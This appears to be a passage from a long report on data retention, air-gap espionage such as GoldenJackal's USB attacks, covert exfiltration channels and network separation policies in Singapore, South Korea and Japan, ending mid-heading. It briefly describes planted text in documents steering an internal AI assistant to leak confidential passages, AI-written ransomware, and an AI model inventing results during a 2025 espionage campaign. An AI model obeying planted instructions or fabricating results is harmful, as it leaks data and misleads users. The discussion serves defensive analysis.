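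The Locked Chats feature that OpenAI introduced in October 2026 is much more modest. It puts chosen conversations behind a PIN and keeps them out of the user's history and search. OpenAI still stores them and hasn't changed its rules on training with them, according to Tronco's *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (2026). 650 KENI's *ChatGPT Adds Ability To Hide Private Chats Using A PIN* (2026) notes that the feature doesn't provide end-to-end encryption. The feature protects against someone who picks up an unlocked phone, but not against a court order or a breach at OpenAI.

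### The case for keeping logs

AI companies also use chats to catch criminals, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign. The group behind it split its attacks into small jobs, so a filter that checked each request in isolation could easily have missed the pattern. Connecting the jobs requires some record of the account's earlier activity, which the provider doesn't have if processing happens on the user's device.

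Under OpenAI's plan for encrypted chats, fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team might see only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats. That would limit how many employees read private chats. But if the automated systems keep no record of harmless-looking requests, they would also have difficulty detecting an attack split into many small parts.

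A provider could instead delete most chats quickly and keep only those its systems flag. Suppose it keeps the 2% of chats it flags for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days. It would then store about 44 days' worth of chats at any time, 94% less than the 730 days' worth it would store if it kept everything for two years. Harm would fall by less than that, because the flagged chats would include many innocent but sensitive ones, such as a novelist's questions about poison or a frightened person's account of a violent partner. Investigators would also lose any part of an attack that the system hadn't flagged within 30 days.

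Providers could reduce that loss by deleting the chats but keeping a short record of each account's behavior, for instance that it scanned 40 networks in a week. A thief would learn much less from this record than from the chats. But the record would be weaker evidence, because an investigator couldn't reread the requests to check whether the account belonged to an attacker or to a company testing its own defenses.

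## Espionage against air-gapped government networks

Governments keep some of their most sensitive computers behind an air gap, disconnected from outside networks, because this makes it much harder to steal data remotely. Between 2019 and 2024, a spying group called GoldenJackal targeted such computers at an embassy and at a European government body. The group relied on employees who carried USB drives between isolated computers and ordinary ones. The security company ESET investigated both intrusions, neither of which involved any known AI.

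### The embassy in Belarus

ESET detected the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. It doesn't know how the group first got in. Its reconstruction of the attack starts with an internet-connected PC that is already infected and an employee who uses the same USB drive on that PC and on an isolated computer.

| Trip | What the drive carries | What happens next |
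| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Into the isolated network | Malware disguised as a folder | The employee opens the "folder" and infects the isolated computer |
| 2. Out | A description of the isolated computer | The connected PC sends it to the attackers' server, which replies with more programs |
| 3. In | Those programs | They run on the isolated computer |
| 4. Out | Documents | The connected PC uploads them |

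The attackers have to fool the employee only once. Matías Porolli of ESET explains in Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* that the employee doesn't have to click on the programs delivered on the third trip, because the malware is already running.

Spying through a drive that an employee carries in and out is very slow. If the drive makes the trip once a week, the attackers wait about two weeks for their first document. An intruder on an ordinary network might try 50 commands in an afternoon, adjusting each one after seeing the result of the last. At one round trip a week, 50 attempts would take almost a year. If a program crashes, the attackers don't find out until the drive comes back, and if the employee switches to a new drive, they may never find out.

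Breaching an air-gapped network is also expensive. ESET saw the 2019 tools only at this embassy, and one of them had settings for the embassy written into its code. An attacker who wants customer records can usually find an easier target.

Some of the reconstruction is inference, because ESET never found the program that copied documents from the isolated computer to the drive, nor the one that first put the malware there. It did find the program that collected files from drives and uploaded them, which would have had little role in crossing the gap unless something was bringing files across. Documents therefore probably left the isolated network, but nobody has published how many or what they contained.

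The US government's definition of an air gap allows people to carry data across by hand, so by that definition the embassy's air gap never failed. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the security training organization SANS, describes isolation as an objective that an organization pursues through its controls, not a fixed condition. That seems a better description of a network that people plug USB drives into every week.

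### The European government body

From May 2022 to March 2024, GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a national government organization in an EU country with a new set of tools that gave infected computers different roles. Some collected files, some passed files and instructions around the internal network, and others sent the results out through Google Drive or Outlook email, where the traffic would look like office work.

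One tool filtered stolen email, discarding messages from a list of senders, many of them newsletters and press offices, and keeping only messages with attachments. ESET thinks the attackers must have been operating for some time to compile such a list. A language model could now sort messages by their content, without a list.

The evidence that anyone crossed an air gap is weaker here than in Belarus. According to ESET, the tool that spread programs by USB drive could be used against isolated computers but wasn't built specifically for them. Other tools copied files from any drive that an employee plugged into an infected PC. This can expose documents from an isolated network without infecting it, because a drive recently used on an isolated computer may still contain them.

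Retention limits would have done almost nothing against either set of tools. The 2019 collector skipped files unchanged in the past seven days, and a later one used a limit of 14 days, probably to avoid copying the same files repeatedly. An intruder who stays for 22 months can still take nearly every new document as it appears, which is the weakness of short retention in the simple model of expected loss. The later collector also took files of any age with words such as "pass", "login" or "key" in their names, so deleting forgotten password lists would have helped.

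Minimizing the data on the drives that crossed the air gap, by erasing them after each transfer, would have helped more. Both of the later collectors listed every file on a drive, including those they didn't copy, so a drive that an office had used for years gave the attackers an index of its past work.

ESET doesn't attribute the group to any country. The code contains a term that two other groups also use, which may mean that the developers speak Russian, but ESET treats this as weak evidence.

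### Earlier toolkits and recent finds

ESET (2021) compared all 17 toolkits then known for attacking air-gapped networks, covering about 15 years. All used USB drives, targeted Windows and served some form of espionage. ESET attributes them all to advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups that usually work for a state. Most could be run entirely remotely, but a few seem to have needed a helper on site to plug in the drive.

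Some of this uniformity comes from how ESET chose the cases. ESET counted a toolkit only if it had a hidden way to pass data between an isolated computer and the attacker, which excluded viruses that crossed the gap but sent nothing back. ESET also had no samples of three of the 17 toolkits, which are known only from leaked documents.

Spies were still building such tools in 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered that December and attributes to a North Korean group. One tool hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that anyone who opens what looks like their own document infects the computer. Another uses the drive to carry commands in and files out. The design closely resembles GoldenJackal's. The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean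 newspaper article, which suggests a target interested in North Korean media. The campaign is good evidence that the group can attack isolated networks, but Park names no air-gapped victim, so there is little evidence that it has succeeded.

In an almost opposite case, staff in Japan's army used an infected USB drive on isolated systems, but the malware had no way to steal anything. 三村 (2026) summarizes the army's September 2026 findings in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず*. A soldier had brought in the drive against the rules. The regional headquarters in Itami registered it as equipment anyway while responding to the 2024 Noto earthquake, and staff used it from April 2024 on systems including some separated from the internet. Nobody ran the required virus checks, and the malware was found only in February 2025. It is unknown when it got onto the drive. The defense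 ministry says the malware was an old type that only copies itself, and that investigators found no leak and no spread to the systems the drive was connected to.

Press reports in June had described something worse. According to *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army*, a Newsweek article reposted by BenLurkin (2026), the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited internal army documents showing that six of eight drives had the malware. Staff had connected them to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. Nikkei linked the virus to a Chinese hacker group, which the ministry hasn't confirmed. The defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, admitted that the army had skipped its checks but said the systems suffered no material effect, according to CNA's *日自衛隊隨身碟藏中國病毒 日防相：未造成實質影響* (2026).

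Even by the ministry's account, staff plugged a forbidden drive carrying a virus into isolated systems without checking it. The virus apparently didn't spread, but a more capable one could have arrived the same way. Getting malware onto an isolated computer can be easy, but getting documents back out is harder.

### How to read the small number of cases

Seventeen toolkits in 15 years is a small number, but it includes only those that were discovered. Security companies learn about most malware from their customers' computers, which report suspicious files automatically. Isolated computers send no such reports, as ESET points out, and several of the 17 toolkits were active for years before anyone exposed them. Nobody knows what share of toolkits researchers find, but if it is one in ten, the real total would be 170, or about 11 a year. Spying tools aimed at governments can stay hidden for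 a long time in any case. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Dangerous new GoSerpent malware is apparently on the hunt for government secrets* that GoSerpent had gone unnoticed for about five years before researchers reported it in July 2026.

A low count also wouldn't prove that air gaps work well. Isolated networks are far less common than connected ones, so they would be attacked less often in total even if the gap gave no protection. A fair comparison needs the number of break-ins per network, and nobody has published how many air-gapped networks exist. The count also covers toolkits, and one toolkit can have many victims.

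The absence of criminals from the list is more informative. Spies try to stay hidden, so undetected espionage could be common, but extortionists have to contact their victims to demand money, and some victims would eventually report it or appear on a leak site. ESET finds that only advanced groups have built tools for air-gapped networks, always for espionage, which fits with the resources the method requires. An air gap probably protects well against extortion gangs and much less well against a government that badly wants particular documents.

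### Leaks by radio, sound and light

Researchers have also shown that malware can leak data from an isolated computer without a removable drive, by making parts of the machine give off a signal that a nearby device records. *SmartAttack* (2025) describes how to send data to a smartwatch using sound too high for people to hear, and reviews earlier methods based on radio, light, magnetism, vibration and heat. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and his colleagues developed many of these methods.

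All of these methods require an already infected computer and a nearby receiver. The table gives the highest rate the researchers reported for four of them, and the time each would need at that rate.

| Method | Signal | Highest rate (bits per second) | Range | Time for 1 GB | Time for a 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LED-it-GO | Hard drive light | 4,000 | Line of sight | 23 days | 0.06 seconds |
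| AirHopper | Radio | 480 | 1 to 7 m | 193 days | 0.5 seconds |
| *SmartAttack* | Ultrasound | 50 | Over 6 m | 5 years | 5 seconds |
| ODINI | Magnetic field | 40 | 1 to 1.5 m | 6 years | 6 seconds |

Real transfers would be slower because of noise, repeated messages and hours when the receiver isn't there. Someone who carries 1 GB out on a USB drive once a week averages about 13,000 bits per second, more than three times the rate of the fastest method in the table.

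These channels are therefore nearly useless for stealing an archive, but they can leak a password or an encryption key. *SPECTER* (2026) describes an attack that sends signals by switching the power to USB devices. Its data rates are so low that the paper suggests using it only for short, valuable secrets. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, notes that this attack, like the others, needs a computer that is already compromised. An organization might keep a large encrypted archive on a connected server and its key on an isolated computer. The air gap then has to protect only the 32-byte key, which any method in the table could leak within seconds.

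Nobody has publicly documented a theft by any of these laboratory methods. In 2021 ESET found alleged cases but none that experts had publicly analyzed, and the tools found since then at GoldenJackal's victims and in the North Korean campaign used USB drives. ESET advises organizations to deal with USB drives before worrying about the laboratory methods. That is sensible for nearly everyone, though the evidence again leaves out undetected attacks, and a leak by ultrasound would leave even less for an investigator to find than an infected drive.

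### What an AI model behind the gap could do

Malware on an isolated computer has had to work mostly without its operators. About half of the toolkits in ESET's review could only send data out, so they carried out a fixed list of tasks chosen in advance. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. An AI model running on the isolated computer could read the files there, select the important ones and try something else when a step failed, without waiting for a drive to bring new commands.

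There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Neither ESET nor Park describes an AI model in any of these toolkits. The nearest example is PromptLock, a ransomware prototype built by New York University researchers that became public in August 2025. As it ran, it used an OpenAI model that anyone can download to write its attack scripts. PromptLock makes the idea plausible because it didn't depend on a company that could ban its account, but it was an experiment and didn't target air-gapped networks.

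Limited hardware makes it harder for malware to run an AI model on an air-gapped computer. The model that PromptLock used needs about 16 GB of memory, more than many office computers can spare, and running it would noticeably slow the computer. According to Newsweek, the Japanese infection was discovered because a soldier reported a slow computer. An organization that runs its own AI model on its air-gapped network would remove this obstacle, because malware could use that model instead.

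If an attacker got a model running inside an air-gapped network, slow channels would become more useful. At 50 bits per second, sending 1 GB of documents by ultrasound takes five years, but a model could read the documents and write a one-page summary. A summary of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which takes eight minutes to send. The thief would have to trust the summary because nobody could check it against the originals, which would make it a bigger problem if the model invented results, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

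AI might make custom tools cheaper for attackers to write. That could matter quite a lot, since the cost of those tools is probably one reason criminals leave isolated networks alone. But AI wouldn't make the drive cross the gap more often. If an employee carries it across every Monday, an attacker who analyzes Monday's files in a minute still has to wait until the next Monday to act on them.

### What isolation costs the defenders

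People who work behind an air gap still need to exchange files with people outside it, and if the approved method is slow, they find another. The drive in Itami was first used during an earthquake response, when staff presumably put more urgent work ahead of ordering equipment.

Private USB drives can be common. Mie Prefecture, a regional government in Japan, checked all of its USB drives in 2026 and counted 12,357 (三村, 2026, *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了 マルウェア 47個を確認、私物USB 3,789個は全廃*). Employees owned 3,789 (about 31%) of the drives, and 47 drives (about one in 263) had malware. The prefecture got rid of the private drives by August 21 and planned to keep a register of all work drives from October. If registered drives are hard to get, some employees will probably start bringing their own again.

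Software updates have to cross the gap too. Somebody has to download each one, check it and carry it in, which makes the NCSC's advice to install updates within hours hard to follow. More frequent deliveries shorten the wait for a fix but give malware more chances to enter. The last column of the table shows the yearly chance of bringing in at least one infected drive if staff picked a random drive from Mie's stock for each delivery and didn't scan it.

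| Deliveries | Average wait for a fix | Deliveries per year | Chance of an infected drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 15 days | 12 | 4% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 52 | 18% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 365 | 75% |

Delaying security updates is less dangerous for an isolated computer than for a connected one, since attackers can't reach most flaws from outside. But they can still exploit flaws that a USB drive triggers. More than three quarters of the toolkits that ESET reviewed used malicious shortcuts or files that run automatically from a drive. Microsoft had fixed over ten critical flaws in Windows shortcuts in ten years.

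An organization can partly avoid this problem by bringing in updates on discs that can't be rewritten and destroying each disc afterward. Malware could still arrive on a disc, but it couldn't use that disc to carry stolen data out. This works for updates but not for ordinary work, because a report written on an air-gapped network usually has to leave it at some point.

In the press release for its review, ESET (2021) recommends disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning drives before use, preventing programs from running directly from a drive, and inspecting isolated systems regularly. It accepts that some organizations can't remove every port. Blocking programs on drives would probably have stopped the fake folder in Belarus. Nobody scanned for the old virus in Japan, but a scan would probably have caught it. Scanning might have missed GoldenJackal's tools, which ESET first described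 publicly more than four years after detecting them.

Isolated networks need regular inspection because they don't receive live alerts from outside. A security company that monitors thousands of connected customers can spot a new attack on one and warn the rest within minutes. An isolated network gets that warning only when somebody carries it in, so until then its own staff have to notice anything unusual.

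The same limit applies to defenses that use AI. Many of them send suspicious files or activity logs to a large model in the cloud, which an isolated network can't do. The organization could instead run a smaller model on its own hardware to check the logs for signs of intrusion, such as a program that starts whenever someone plugs in a drive. That would fill some of the gap in monitoring. A defense ministry could do this at a reasonable cost, but an embassy with one technician probably couldn't. The model would also need updates, which would have to come in on a drive.

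## Singapore, South Korea and Japan cut office computers off from the internet

An embassy can keep a few secret computers behind an air gap, but a tax office, bank or hospital exchanges documents with outsiders all day. Singapore, South Korea and Japan therefore kept work computers in many offices connected to one another but off the internet, an arrangement called network separation. All three countries have since loosened the separation.

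### How a separated office works

The simplest arrangement gives an employee two machines. Officials in Singapore could ask for a second device that could browse the web but not reach government email or citizens' data, according to GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government*. It was usually a tablet or a second laptop on the office Wi-Fi, according to Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?*.

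The second machine can also be virtual. In remote browsing, a web page opens on a separate server, and the employee's computer receives only a picture of it. In its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), Singapore's Ministry of Health compares the server to a decontamination room in which someone opens a letter, photographs it and passes on only the photograph. A virtual desktop runs a whole set of office programs this way. Malicious code in a web page can't run on the employee's computer, but the employee can still type a password into a fake page.

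Downloaded files need a separate route to the work computer. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes one in *Secure Internet Surfing*, in which a program isolates possible malware in a file and passes on only the clean content. This can remove a malicious program hidden in a document, but it probably wouldn't remove a false statement or an instruction aimed at an AI assistant, because both are ordinary text.

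Some systems also need a permanent connection to the outside, for example to process payments. In August 2018 Singapore told 11 critical sectors, including government, to remove every connection to unsecured outside networks. A sector with a strong reason to keep a connection had to use a one-way gateway, or a secured gateway if data had to flow both ways, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems* (2018). Each two-way connection is a possible way out for stolen data, so every such exception weakens the separation.

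### Singapore's civil service

Singapore began disconnecting its civil servants' office computers from the internet in 2016 and planned to finish by June 2017. *Singapore to cut off internet access for government workers* (Liang, 2016) put the workforce at about 120,000 and cited a local newspaper's figure of 100,000 affected computers.

GovTech calls the policy a "last-resort measure", adopted because no mature product at the time could secure government data. It says the policy impeded productivity, but not by how much. If 100,000 people each lost five minutes per working day to switching devices, the total would equal the work of about 1,040 full-time employees. The benefit is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the thefts that disconnection prevented.

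### The SingHealth theft

The policy did not cover public hospitals. Their technology agency, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), had considered internet separation but chose remote browsing because hospital staff needed the internet for daily work, according to Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018). IHiS was still testing remote browsing when intruders stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, the largest of the country's three public healthcare groups.

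According to Ee's *Prevention Is No Cure*, the intruders infected a workstation in August 2017, probably through a deceptive email. From December they moved between machines and took over administrators' accounts, and on June 26, 2018 they reached the database, which covered more than five million patients. They copied records until July 4, when an administrator noticed unusual queries and blocked them. The stolen records included names, national identity numbers, addresses, birth dates and, for about 160,000 people, the medicines they had received. The intruders repeatedly searched for the prime minister's records.

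A retention limit would have done very little to limit the SingHealth theft. SingHealth notified patients who had visited since May 2015, so the thieves apparently took details of people it had treated in the previous three years or so, many of whom were probably still patients.

Internet separation would probably have helped much more. Four days after the government disclosed the theft, Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said that it "could and should have" separated the hospitals, as it had the civil service. He argued that this would have disrupted the attack and given the intruders fewer computers to target (Teo, 2018, *DPM Teo Chee Hean at the Public Service Engineering Conference 2018*).

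The infected email might still have arrived, because Singapore's separated computers could receive email. But malware has to contact its operators to get commands and send back what it finds, and a separated workstation has no ordinary internet connection for doing so. The SingHealth intruders needed ten months of trial and error to reach the database. Without a connection, they would have had to find an exception to the separation or use something like the USB drives used against the embassy in Belarus.

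The official inquiry also found many failures unrelated to separation. It concluded that the theft was not inevitable, according to *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a statement from MDDI, the ministry responsible for digital policy. Staff failed to act on clear signs of an attack, and many of the technical weaknesses could have been fixed beforehand. The inquiry was less definite than Teo about separation. It recommended an internet access strategy that minimizes exposure to outside threats, which could mean remote browsing or full separation.

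Singapore's privacy regulator fined IHiS and SingHealth a total of S$1 million, or about 67 cents per patient. Ee suggests that hospitals might keep the records of very prominent patients on paper, which would have protected the prime minister's records but nobody else's.

### What the cut-off did to hospitals

SingHealth's computers lost internet access on July 20, 2018, and those of the other two public healthcare groups had followed by July 23. The government ordered the cut-off because it had seen more malicious activity after July 4, though no further theft of patient data. The inquiry's report, quoted in *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (barnoldlaw, 2019), records no suspicious activity after the cut-off. IHiS also reset passwords, rebuilt servers and blocked the addresses that the attackers were using, so this result can't be attributed to the separation alone.

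Before the disconnection, hospitals used the internet to receive laboratory reports, register births and deaths, refer patients to private doctors and process insurance claims, according to the Ministry of Health's *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018). Afterward, staff had to share a few connected workstations. Some patients waited longer to see a doctor, partly because doctors had to look up references on a separate computer. Doctors and other employees told a newspaper that the change had significantly disrupted their routine work, according to RSIS's *Doctors, Medical Workers Facing Brunt of Disruption Following Internet Separation* (2018).

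The most worrying effect was on stroke care. Hospitals without their own neurologists had specialists assess suspected stroke patients over internet video calls. The cut-off interfered with these calls, so engineers had to provide a dedicated line. An hour's delay can cause a stroke patient permanent brain damage, a much greater harm than the theft of an address.

The ministry said in August 2018 that the remaining problems did not compromise patient safety. By January 2019 it had acknowledged "challenges in the provision of patient care" in areas including emergency treatment and decisions about prescriptions. It has not reported any injuries from the cut-off or published an estimate of lost staff time.

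IHiS had been cautious about separation for these reasons. The ministry's *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* (2018) points out that Hong Kong's Hospital Authority and the American provider Kaiser Permanente had not adopted full separation either.

In 2019 the ministry proposed matching internet access to each job. Some administrative staff would have none, and most employees would use a separate device. Clinicians who urgently needed to compare a patient's record with, say, an online database of toxins would get remote browsing on the same computer. This seems sensible, since it adds risk only where a delay could hurt a patient.

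OpenGov Asia reports that hospitals later introduced remote browsing while keeping their computers otherwise cut off from the internet. The civil service also adopted it, so officials no longer need a second device, although they have to request approval for sites. Singapore has ended up close to the solution IHiS preferred before the theft. IHiS probably erred by leaving the hospitals without either protection while it tested remote browsing, the better of the two.

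### The server that joined South Korea's military networks

South Korea began separating its government networks before Singapore did. Under a National Intelligence Service policy, public agencies kept the network for sensitive work separate from the one connected to the internet. The armed forces also kept their internal network separate from the internet.

In September 2016 hackers got into that internal network through a server at a military data center. Somebody had connected the server to both the internal network and the internet, and nobody had removed the link. The defense ministry blamed North Korea. In October 2017 lawmaker Rhee Cheol-hee disclosed that the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of data, including wartime plans drawn up with the United States. The ministry had still not identified about 80% of it.

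A thief taking one gigabyte a week by USB drive would need four and a half years to steal that much. A connection of 100 megabits per second could carry it in a little over five hours. Separating a network from the internet greatly slows theft, but one forgotten link removes that advantage for the whole network.

Staff may also trust machines on a separated network too much. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told a conference in Seoul in November 2026 that separation does little to stop an attack from spreading after someone gets in, iNews24 reported. Illumio sells products that limit such spreading, but the military and SingHealth breaches support the claim. An organization can look for forgotten links to the internet by having every internal machine regularly try to contact an outside address. AI agents make these checks more urgent, because an agent on the internal network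 could run the same test for an attacker.

### Why South Korea's banks wanted the rule relaxed

South Korea extended network separation to financial companies in 2013. By 2024 its financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), thought the rule caused inefficiency and hindered research. Most generative AI services run over the internet, so banks could not use them on their internal networks. The *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) proposed to allow AI and more cloud software case by case, then to replace the detailed rules with broad principles and stricter penalties.

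On April 20, 2026, the FSC let companies use cloud software for office work on their internal networks without individual approval. The exemption doesn't cover information that identifies customers or describes their credit, according to the FSC's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026). A bank can therefore manage projects in the cloud but can't store loan files there.

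The FSC took its next step in May, in response to AI-enabled attacks. It was concerned about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and offered one-year exemptions to companies that wanted to use advanced AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. The exemptions were open to 49 large companies, according to the FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). 이데일리's *금융위, 신한·하나·우리·카뱅 등 10개사 망분리 완화…AI 활용 허용* (2026) reports that the first ten included the banks Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank.

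In encouraging early results, the models examined millions of lines of code within hours and found flaws regardless of their users' skill, according to *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* (도, 2026). In September the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said closing networks and restricting access "can no longer keep pace with evolving AI attacks", The Investor reported. The FSC then made 75 companies eligible for the 15 places in a second round, according to its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).

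Lee's argument is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A bank can have an outside model check its program code without connecting its customer database to anything, because the code contains no customer records if programmers have followed the rules. But using a cloud model to watch for intruders requires a lasting connection from the internal network.

Companies also faced obstacles other than the rule. The lawmaker Park Min-kyu told a parliamentary hearing that only 20 of the 49 eligible companies had applied for the first round (도, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*). Park blamed the cost of building a system that a company might have to switch off after a year. Savings banks average about six security employees each, so many would struggle even with permanent permission.

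Financial companies already used AI despite network separation, averaging 6.9 AI services each, up 24%, according to 이 (2026), in *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"*. The drawback of the rule is the additional AI use it prevented, which nobody has measured.

### The bank thefts of October 2026

The FSC's plans ran into trouble when attackers using AI stole customer data from several financial companies. Shinhan lost data on about 25,000 customers and Hana on 89, according to *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* (박 and 조, 2026). Woori detected an attempt but had found no leak. The savings bank Yegaram lost about 40,000 records. These add up to about 65,000, close to the 67,000 people in the FBI's account of ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, so the reports may describe the same campaign.

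On October 4 Lee repeated that banks needed AI to defend themselves against AI. Two days later the FSC postponed naming the companies in the second round.

Both sides used the thefts to support their arguments. Supporters of separation argued that it had protected the banks' core financial data, and that companies should first secure neglected systems such as websites for loan agents. Opponents argued that an old rule was keeping banks from using the best defenses. A senior official said the rule had little direct connection to the leaks.

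The official is probably right. Shinhan and Hana both had exemptions, but so did Woori, and the exemptions covered only security tools. Three banks are too few to show whether the exemptions mattered. The supporters' claim about core data is plausible, though it would be stronger if investigators had found that the attackers tried and failed to reach the core systems from the websites. Separation could not protect the leaked data if the banks had placed it on the connected side.

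By December the FSC was moving ahead again. It plans to lift network separation for companies with strong security and to set up a team that month to work out the details, according to *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026). The same plan would loosen the consent rules for personal credit information and let companies share some of it with affiliates and business partners. Copies of customer data would then be held in more places, while some companies would no longer have to keep their networks separate. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but together they increase the possible loss from a single breach.

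Smaller companies may have the most difficulty. *금융권 AI 보안망, 당국에 기대서만은 안 된다* (이, 2026) warns that more outside connections bring more weaknesses, which smaller companies lack the staff and money to deal with. A consultant at the November conference advised companies to plan their security spending over three to five years before separation ends.

### Sorting government data into three grades

South Korea's government is also replacing its 19-year-old policy of uniform separation. Son explains that the new framework divides data into classified, sensitive and open grades and protects each differently, so that staff can use AI and cloud services with less sensitive material. The framework's guidelines took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market*.

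Kang Bong-ho, an executive at the security company FasooAI, wrote in Digital Today that open data could exceed 80% of all data at agencies that serve the public. If so, the old policy imposed a heavy burden to protect information that anyone was allowed to see.

With sorting, though, a sensitive document wrongly marked as open loses the protection it would have had under uniform separation. If an agency has 200,000 sensitive or classified documents and makes this mistake with 1% of them, 2,000 lose their protection. Several harmless documents can also reveal something sensitive when combined, and AI makes combining them much easier.

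The framework is voluntary, and the government has had to offer incentives because many agencies have held back. It calls for agencies to spend at least 15% of their technology budgets on security and assign at least 10% of their technology staff to it, according to Digital Today.

### Japan's pension leak and its three municipal networks

In May 2015 employees of the Japan Pension Service opened malicious email attachments, and intruders stole about 1.25 million records containing names and pension numbers, most of them with birth dates. The intruders didn't reach the main pension database, which was separate from the internet. They took the records from shared folders on the connected office network, where staff had put copies from the database.

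People had made the copies for ordinary work, such as preparing letters to pensioners. Deleting each one afterward would have greatly reduced the theft without changing the network. Separation alone encourages people to make such copies, because the original is inconvenient to use.

Japan was about to introduce national identity numbers, which municipalities would store alongside tax and welfare records. The internal affairs ministry had municipalities divide their systems into three layers.

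| Layer | Typical contents | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident records | Identity numbers, tax and welfare files | No internet access |
| Administration | Internal documents and staff systems | A closed network between governments |
| Internet | Outside email and web browsing | The internet, through a gateway that each prefecture's municipalities share |

A shared gateway let a village with one technician have the same monitoring as a city. In a 2020 review, the ministry credited the layers with a large drop in security incidents but also found that they made work less efficient. The drop is decent evidence that separation stops common malware, but weaker evidence that it stops skilled spies, whose intrusions might not be detected and counted.

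The layers did not stop people from carrying data out. In June 2022 a contractor's employee copied details of all of Amagasaki's roughly 460,000 residents to a USB drive for work at another site, then lost the drive. Someone found it within days, and the city confirmed no leak. A copy with only the people and details needed for the job would have put far fewer residents at risk.

After the 2020 review, municipalities could move office computers to the internet layer if they added stronger monitoring. Staff would then reach internal systems through a virtual desktop. A later option lets computers stay in the administration layer and connect directly to approved cloud services. This suits a municipality that wants one cloud product without rebuilding its network, but makes it dependent on the provider's security. In both arrangements, the most sensitive resident records stay off the internet.

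### Running AI inside the separated network

An organization can use AI and still keep its network separate by running a model on its own computers inside that network. South Korea is trying a version of this for government. In September 2025 the security company Fasoo announced its part in a pilot that applies the new data grades to an AI platform shared by many agencies, according to Asia Business Daily. The banks' exemptions instead allow companies to use outside AI from within their internal networks, according to another Asia Business Daily article.

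| Risk | Model inside the network | Outside model through a gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI provider stores or leaks prompts | Removed | Remains |
| The assistant sends data to a stranger's server | Removed if no route out exists | Depends on the gateway |
| Planted text in a file changes an answer | Remains | Remains |
| An employee sees files meant for others | Remains | Remains |
| An intruder inside the network questions the assistant | Remains | Remains |

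Running the model inside the network removes the risks that depend on an outside company or connection, such as an EchoLeak-style attack or a court order to an AI provider.

Documents from outside can still contain planted text. This text could make the assistant give wrong answers or copy a confidential passage into a report that an employee later sends out through the approved channel. That leak would be slow and unreliable, but it would pass any check that scans only for malware. Having a person read outgoing documents helps, though people get careless when nearly every document is harmless.

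The more serious danger may be an intruder who is already inside. The SingHealth intruders needed ten months to reach the patient database. If a hospital let every employee question an assistant with access to such a database, an intruder with one employee's password might get patient details on the first day. The hospital could prevent this by having the assistant check each user's permissions before retrieving anything and by limiting how many records it returns. An assistant that helps a pharmacist needs to look up one patient's medicines at a time, not list everyone who takes a particular drug.

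Besides saved chats, many assistants keep an index of passages from the organization's documents. If the organization deletes a document but not its entry in the index, an employee or intruder may still be able to retrieve the text.

A shared platform like South Korea's spreads the cost of hardware and specialists across many agencies. This matters if the alternative is for a savings bank's six security employees to run a model themselves. But the platform gathers the agencies' documents in one place, so a mistake in its access controls could expose one agency's files to another.

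An outside model avoids most of those costs and is easier to keep up to date. The data that leaves the network then depends on the task. South Korean banks testing their own systems produce lists of flaws, report their findings to the government and may share information about weaknesses with foreign AI companies. An unfixed flaw is worth more to an attacker than most customer records. Once the bank has fixed the flaw, the detailed report is much less useful to anyone, so the bank would lose very little under a short retention limit.

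## US federal courts move sealed filings to paper

Keeping documents on paper disconnects them more fully than separating networks does, but organizations mostly use paper to keep operating when their computers are down. US federal courts adopted it in 2021, and some expanded its use in 2025, to stop spies from stealing sealed filings.

The courts' electronic filing system, CM/ECF, contains documents from 65 million cases in more than 200 courts, according to MeriTalk. Lawyers file documents through it, and the public can read most of them on a linked website called PACER. When a judge seals a document, the public can't see it. Sealed documents may name an informant, contain a company's trade secrets or show that prosecutors are about to arrest someone. Before 2021, courts generally kept sealed documents in the same system as public ones and relied on access controls to hide them.

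### The rule of January 2021

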